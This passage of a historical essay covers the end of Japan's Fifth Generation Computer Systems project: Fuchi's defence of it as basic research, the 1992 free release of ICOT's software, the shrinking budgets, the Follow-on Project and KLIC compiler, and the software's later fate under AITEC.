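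Fuchi denied that the 1981 conference had been deceptive. Most people at the time expected artificial intelligence to be of no practical use, and he saw value in a positive attitude, whether the technology took ten years or fifty. He believed this attitude was why the project drew such remarkable reactions. But if the grand vision made the project famous, its planners share responsibility for the disappointment that followed.

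The date when ICOT gave up translation is harder to establish. Fuchi did not invent the point in 1992, because he had already said in his 1987 talk that the project "does not directly include machine translation". He added that a national project to compile large electronic dictionaries, which translation programs need, had begun as an idea within the FGCS project and then become independent. This supports his account that the plan narrowed. But he gave the talk five years after the launch, so it cannot confirm that the planners had dropped translation before work began. JIPDEC's closing summary in Japanese puts the parallel inference prototype at the centre of the project, but JIPDEC wrote it when the outcome was known. The best evidence for Fuchi's account is still the prototype's speed range, which the planners had set by 1981, though the broad goals may have faded more gradually than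 he remembered.

### Basic research and five more years

Fuchi defended the lack of products by saying that the project was basic research. Companies could not sell its results immediately, which in his view made it even more suitable as a national project. He estimated that the technology would need about five more years to mature. He said that basic research often takes ten or twenty years to reach business use, and gave as examples the Unix operating system, the C programming language, and RISC, an approach to chip design that uses simple, fast instructions.

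Fuchi had taken a similar position in 1984, when he told Creative Computing that anyone who wanted short-term benefits did not need a national project, because individual companies could handle that. In the same interview he expected the real impact to be on personal computers rather than mainframes, but by 1992 he was describing a future in which parallel inference might replace the mainframe.

Stevens gave the principle behind this defence when he argued that funders should not confuse basic research with advanced development. He also said they should know from the beginning how they will evaluate a project and be able to tell a negative result from incompetence. By that standard, the lack of a market is weak evidence against GHC, which was a new idea in language design. It is stronger evidence against the hardware, because producing 500 workstations and five versions of a parallel machine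 is closer to development, and a special processor only makes sense if it stays ahead of the ones already for sale.

MITI's purpose is also disputed. According to Kahaner, Furukawa wrote that the planners had wanted to contribute to science, "with all its inherent risks". *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* states that MITI started the project to boost Japan's computer industry. A ministry of trade and industry would naturally have both aims. But if MITI did want to help the industry, the companies' "not much" counts against the project as policy, however good the research was.

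Fuchi's comparison has two weaknesses. Unix and C both succeeded, and he did not mention the many technologies that never matured. They also spread partly because programmers could use them on many makes of computer, whereas most of ICOT's software still ran only on ICOT's machines. Fuchi himself said that many researchers thought Japanese industry had already caught up with ICOT. If they were right, companies might not need the project's results in five years either.

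Furukawa forecast, in figures Kahaner passed on in 1993, that by 2000 about ten processors would fit on one board and 500 to 1,000 in a large cabinet, and that the cost of each processor would halve every three years. One board would run at about 20 million LIPS, so fifty boards, with 500 processors, would reach 1 billion LIPS, the top of the range the planners had set in 1981. The forecast is a plausible extrapolation from the pace of chip-making, but chip-making was improving ordinary processors too, so the forecast is no reason to expect that anyone would prefer a machine built for logic programs.

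### The participants reply

American computer scientists got a longer defence in March 1993, when *Communications of the ACM*, the magazine of a large computing society, published *The Fifth Generation Project* (Shapiro, Warren and colleagues, 1993), 58 pages of what its nine contributors called personal perspectives. All nine were close to the project. Fuchi, Furukawa, Ueda and Takashi Chikayama, who designed KL1, wrote from ICOT's side, and Tick had worked there. Shapiro, Warren, Kahn and Robert Kowalski, a founder of logic programming, came from the wider field. None of them represented a company that had tried to use the technology. Warren, Kahn and Tick had already stated their criticisms in 1992, and Furukawa and Shapiro had set out their positions at about the same time.

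Furukawa conceded that Prolog had been inadequate for parallel work, but defended the project by its research results, including a way of using partial evaluation to produce compilers. An interpreter is a program that reads another program and carries it out step by step. Much of its work depends only on the program it is reading. Partial evaluation does that part once, in advance, and leaves a faster program that needs only the data. Furukawa wrote that ICOT's researchers could use this method to obtain a compiler for a new language simply by describing an interpreter for it. This is a real advance in programming technique, but newspaper readers in 1992 probably would not have recognised it as what Japan had promised.

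Shapiro defended the project by judging it against two goals he had described in 1982. The first was to develop integrated systems "suitable for the major computer applications of the next decade", and the second was to raise Japan's prestige by refuting the accusation that it only exploited other countries' knowledge. In June 1992 he judged that the project had fully achieved both, although its international impact was smaller than he had hoped. His claim about prestige is plausible, given how highly foreign specialists rated GHC, but his claim about the systems is harder to reconcile with his own complaint that the applications' setting was artificial.

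## The free software and the extension to 1995

Accounts of the FGCS project date its end to 1992, 1993 or 1995, because MITI wound it down in steps. The original ten years ended in March 1992. According to the summary that Kahaner relayed, a re-examination of the plan halfway through the final stage had added an eleventh year for ICOT to evaluate and improve the complete system. FGCS'92 took place in this extra year, and the project proper ended in March 1993. A two-year Follow-on Project then moved the software to ordinary computers, and ICOT's research centre closed at the end of March 1995.

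The money and staff shrank in the same steps. Uchida (1994), in *General Report of the FGCS Folow-on Project*, gives these figures for the last four years:

| Fiscal year (from April) | Phase | Budget (billion yen) | ICOT researchers | Company staff under contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | Tenth year | 7.2 | 90 | 500 |
| 1992 | Extra year | 3.6 | 60 (October) | 200 |
| 1993 | Follow-on Project | 1.3 | 40 | 50 |
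| 1994 | Follow-on Project | 1.3 | 40 | 50 |

The budgets from April 1992 onwards came to 6.2 billion yen. A much later newspaper retelling, Asia Business Daily's *1980s Japan 5th Generation Computer Project*, incorrectly says that the government withdrew all budget support in 1992.

### The offer of June 1992

During the week of the conference, MITI announced that anyone could have ICOT's software, including the source code, for free. ICOT's terms let people use, modify, copy and distribute the programs as long as every copy carried a notice disclaiming any warranty. At the workshop, Shapiro had suggested a policy like that of GNU, a free-software project whose licence requires anyone who distributes a changed version to share its source code. ICOT's terms had no such requirement, so a company could build the programs into a product and keep its own changes secret.

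In its first software newsletter, ICOT (1992) counted 71 programs: 20 experimental applications, 19 for natural language, 13 for representing knowledge, 11 for problem solving and theorem proving, and 8 for symbol processing. The programs varied greatly in size. The operating system PIMOS, which took up 7.7 megabytes when compressed, counted as one program, and so did a 40-kilobyte tool for designing robots.

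The first 43 programs went onto the internet on 7 August 1992, but only for people abroad. The server for Japan was not ready, and in its newsletter of that day (1992) ICOT invited anyone in Japan who could not wait to come to the office and copy the programs. Japanese users got access on 7 September. The total later rose to 100. ICOT's list of the software gives release dates from 1992 to 1994, but Uchida planned the last 16 for March 1995, so the list presumably uses fiscal years.

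According to ICOT's fifth newsletter (1993), over 500 people had used the server and taken more than 2,000 files by 27 January 1993. Uchida put the total by December 1994 at 12,000 files sent to 2,200 sites in 45 countries. About 40% of the transfers went to Japan and 30% to the United States.

These figures show that people were curious about the software, and Uchida admitted that ICOT had wondered whether anyone would be. The figures are poor evidence of use, since someone who downloaded a program but lacked the machine to run it would count the same as someone who worked with it for a year. The count could also be too low, because the terms allowed people to pass copies on without telling ICOT.

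### Retreat or contribution?

Pollack's story in the Times presented the offer as a sign of retreat. In the keynote, which Yamamoto and Barron reprinted with Kahaner's report, Fuchi presented it as a duty, saying the results had to be available worldwide, source code included, as "international common public assets". Kahaner gave more practical reasons, writing that MITI wanted more users and more international cooperation. He thought the offer was intelligent because the software would otherwise probably have remained unused outside Japan.

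Some evidence suggests that the offer was more than a reaction to disappointment. Kahaner wrote that the idea had been under discussion for about a year. Shapiro reread his 1982 report and found that he had described a plan to make the results available to the international community. He considered the free release consistent with that plan.

But MITI was also giving up very little by releasing the software. Around the end of the project, it set up a high-level committee to assess the results. Uchida reports that the committee rated them highly as academic work but found them too far from the market's needs for computer companies to commercialise within a few years. Giving the software away would have been much harder if companies had been preparing to sell it. MITI could still have sincerely wanted to contribute to science.

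### Programs without a machine to run on

Of the 71 programs, 36 were in KL1 and 19 were in ESP, an extended Prolog that ICOT designed for the PSI. More than three quarters of the programs were therefore written for computers that few people outside the project had.

The ESP programs were easier to adapt. With slight changes, they ran on Unix workstations, the computers researchers usually used at the time, through a system called Common ESP. A Japanese company, the AI Language Research Institute, gave Common ESP away for academic use.

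A KL1 program needed a Multi-PSI or a PIM. ICOT offered two substitutes. One was a program that imitated a Multi-PSI, but it ran only on a PSI-III, the latest model of ICOT's own workstation. The other, PDSS, ran on Unix. ICOT had used it to develop PIMOS and recommended it for learning the language, but it was too slow and limited for large programs. A legal scholar who downloaded HELIC-II in 1992 could therefore read how it worked, and might get small parts of it to run, but could not try it on a case.

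### The workshop's advice

The experts at the June workshop agreed that ICOT should continue in some form and move its software to ordinary machines. Shapiro predicted that without ICOT's support the software would "simply die". He wanted versions for Unix workstations, commercial parallel computers and even PCs, along with proper documentation, teaching material and a consulting service.

Shapiro's most original proposal was that ICOT offer research groups around the world grants of about 10 million yen a year for two or three years, so that people who needed an application could develop it themselves. Outside referees would rank the grant proposals. Fifty such grants would cost 500 million yen a year, about 7% of ICOT's 1991 budget. Shapiro expected a much higher return from the grants than from another team of programmers inside ICOT. The users would also find faults in the system and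 force ICOT to document it properly.

Warren was more concerned about keeping the people together. He recommended a much smaller institute, modelled on SICS in Sweden, with selected long-term staff instead of engineers on loan and a focused but flexible programme. He also asked whether the PIM might become a commercial product if it supported standard languages and a standard operating system.

Warren was pessimistic about help from Britain. The British trade ministry paid for research only if industry covered half the cost, and he doubted that British companies would pay for work tied to ICOT's special machines. He thought most companies would find the benefits too distant even with the software on standard machines.

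The advice probably did not change ICOT's main plans. Uchida dates the decision to hold a Follow-on Project to June 1992 and says ICOT announced it at FGCS'92. Shapiro noted that some of his suggestions matched existing plans. The project was similar in size to Warren's institute, but it lasted only two years and still depended on borrowed staff. Many researchers had already stayed four or five years, longer than their companies normally allowed, and had to go back, but ICOT kept the leaders of its main research topics and recruited about 20 new people.

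### KLIC

The Follow-on Project's technical goals were to make KL1, with the main functions of PIMOS, available on Unix machines and to move the most interesting applications there. ICOT had been working on more than 50 research themes and now had to drop most of them.

In a schedule published in January 1993, ICOT planned an experimental version for specialists in April and a version for ordinary users in September. The September version would run on a single processor, ten times as fast as PDSS. A parallel version would follow in the second quarter of 1994.

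The new system, KLIC, translates a KL1 program into C, which a C compiler then turns into instructions for the particular machine. Practically every Unix machine already had a C compiler, so ICOT did not have to write a new version of KL1 for every make of computer, and it benefited from the work that manufacturers had put into their compilers. Programmers could also combine KL1 with existing C programs, which had been impossible on the PIM.

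KLIC arrived slightly late. ICOT's sixth newsletter (1993) announced the single-processor version on 14 October 1993, and Uchida dates its release to November. ICOT first released the parallel version in September 1994, but was still debugging it that December and planned the public release for early 1995.

ICOT described the results at a closing symposium in Tokyo in December 1994. Chikayama (1994) reported in *Parallel Basic Software* that KLIC ran standard test programs about twice as fast as SICStus Prolog, a widely used commercial-quality system. Much of this advantage arose because KL1, unlike Prolog, never goes back on a choice. Neither Chikayama nor Uchida compared KLIC with PDSS, so the promised tenfold speed-up is hard to check.

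Uchida reports that KLIC reached 2 million LIPS on a Sun workstation and 3.7 million on a DEC machine. ICOT had put the speed of one PIM processor at no more than 600,000 LIPS. A single DEC processor was at least six times as fast, and about 70 of them, if none ever had to wait, would have matched ICOT's projected total for a full PIM/p. The gap is large, though the comparison is rough because Uchida does not name his test program.

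Newer chips account for some of that gap. ICOT also ran KLIC on a PIM/p to see what the special hardware contributed. The original version of KL1 made full use of the machine's special features, and ICOT had more than doubled that version's speed during the Follow-on Project. KLIC used only simple instructions of the kind found on any modern chip. On average the two were about equally fast, which Chikayama had not expected.

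The test favoured KLIC somewhat, because the original version was also built to run on several processors sharing a memory, which slowed it down even on one. But Chikayama suspected that some of the special design had not helped. The original version reclaimed unused memory continually, which slowed it more than it helped. It also used 64 bits for each pointer (the address of a piece of data) where KLIC used 32, so less data fitted into the processor's fast cache memory. Clark and Warren had argued in 1992 that commercial processors would overtake ICOT's. By the end of 1994 ICOT's own measurements largely supported them, at least for single processors. Communication between processors was still slower on commercial machines, and ICOT had to redesign some programs to exchange fewer messages.

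KLIC did not make the whole collection usable. ICOT's *NOTICES FOR IFS KL1 PROGRAM EXECUTION ON KLIC* warned that moving large programs to it was "fairly difficult", because they relied heavily on PIMOS. There were also smaller incompatibilities. For example, an early version could not handle decimal fractions, and on most machines it stored whole numbers in 28 bits instead of 32. ICOT therefore reworked selected programs itself, including HELIC-II, the protein aligner and the theorem prover MGTP. It rewrote parts of its database system, Kappa, directly in C, which brought Kappa close to the speed of ordinary databases.

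### Who used the results

The clearest scientific result came from MGTP, which ICOT and researchers at the Australian National University used on a PIM to settle some open problems about quasigroups. A finite quasigroup is a square table in which every symbol appears exactly once in each row and column. Mathematicians ask whether a table of a given size can also satisfy certain equations, and there are so many possible tables that a computer has to rule out most of them without trying each one. People outside ICOT cared about this problem, unlike those in most of the 1992 demonstrations.

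The other users were mainly in universities. Uchida reported that dozens of universities in Japan and abroad were teaching parallel programming with KLIC, and that ICOT had set up 15 small projects with Japanese professors. Several of these professors were former ICOT leaders. Fuchi was now at the University of Tokyo, Furukawa at Keio and Ueda at Waseda. About 30 researchers from the project had moved to major universities between 1991 and 1993. Warren's university, Bristol, was helping to develop a debugger for KLIC, despite his doubts about official British support. Uchida thought that computer companies had recently become more supportive too, but he named no company using the software in a product.

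He said the Follow-on Project's other purpose was to provide a "soft-landing" for what had been Japan's largest national project in computer technology. The soft landing largely worked for the staff. The PIMs went to universities as well.

### After March 1995

The research centre closed on schedule, but ICOT (1995) told users that distribution and maintenance of the software would continue. The Research Institute for Advanced Information Technology (AITEC) took over the work that year. AITEC was a new body within JIPDEC, which had planned the project in 1979.

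AITEC then introduced grants very like those Shapiro had proposed, but much smaller. In fiscal 1995 it asked researchers who had worked closely with ICOT for proposals to develop software based on the collection. According to AITEC, 48 reviewers assessed 27 proposals, of which it funded 22. It later opened the competition more widely. AITEC's *Contract Research Project Announcement for Advanced Software for FY 1997* (1997) offered about 1.5 million yen to each of some 20 projects, or 30 million yen in all, whereas Shapiro had proposed 500 million a year.

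Shapiro's prediction that the software would die came true for much of the collection. AITEC's *ICOT Free Software* says that some of the programs cannot run on current machines, and that the institute keeps the full set online mainly to show what the two projects developed. According to ICOT's list, almost all of the software needs the project's own hardware.

KLIC has lasted much longer. Ueda released a maintenance version 25 years after the first (*KL1 to C compiler system*, 2018). Since Ueda designed the language on which KL1 is based, this is weak evidence of wider demand. But the compiler runs on Linux and Mac computers, and its parallel version, written for separate machines that exchange messages, also works on a single multicore chip.
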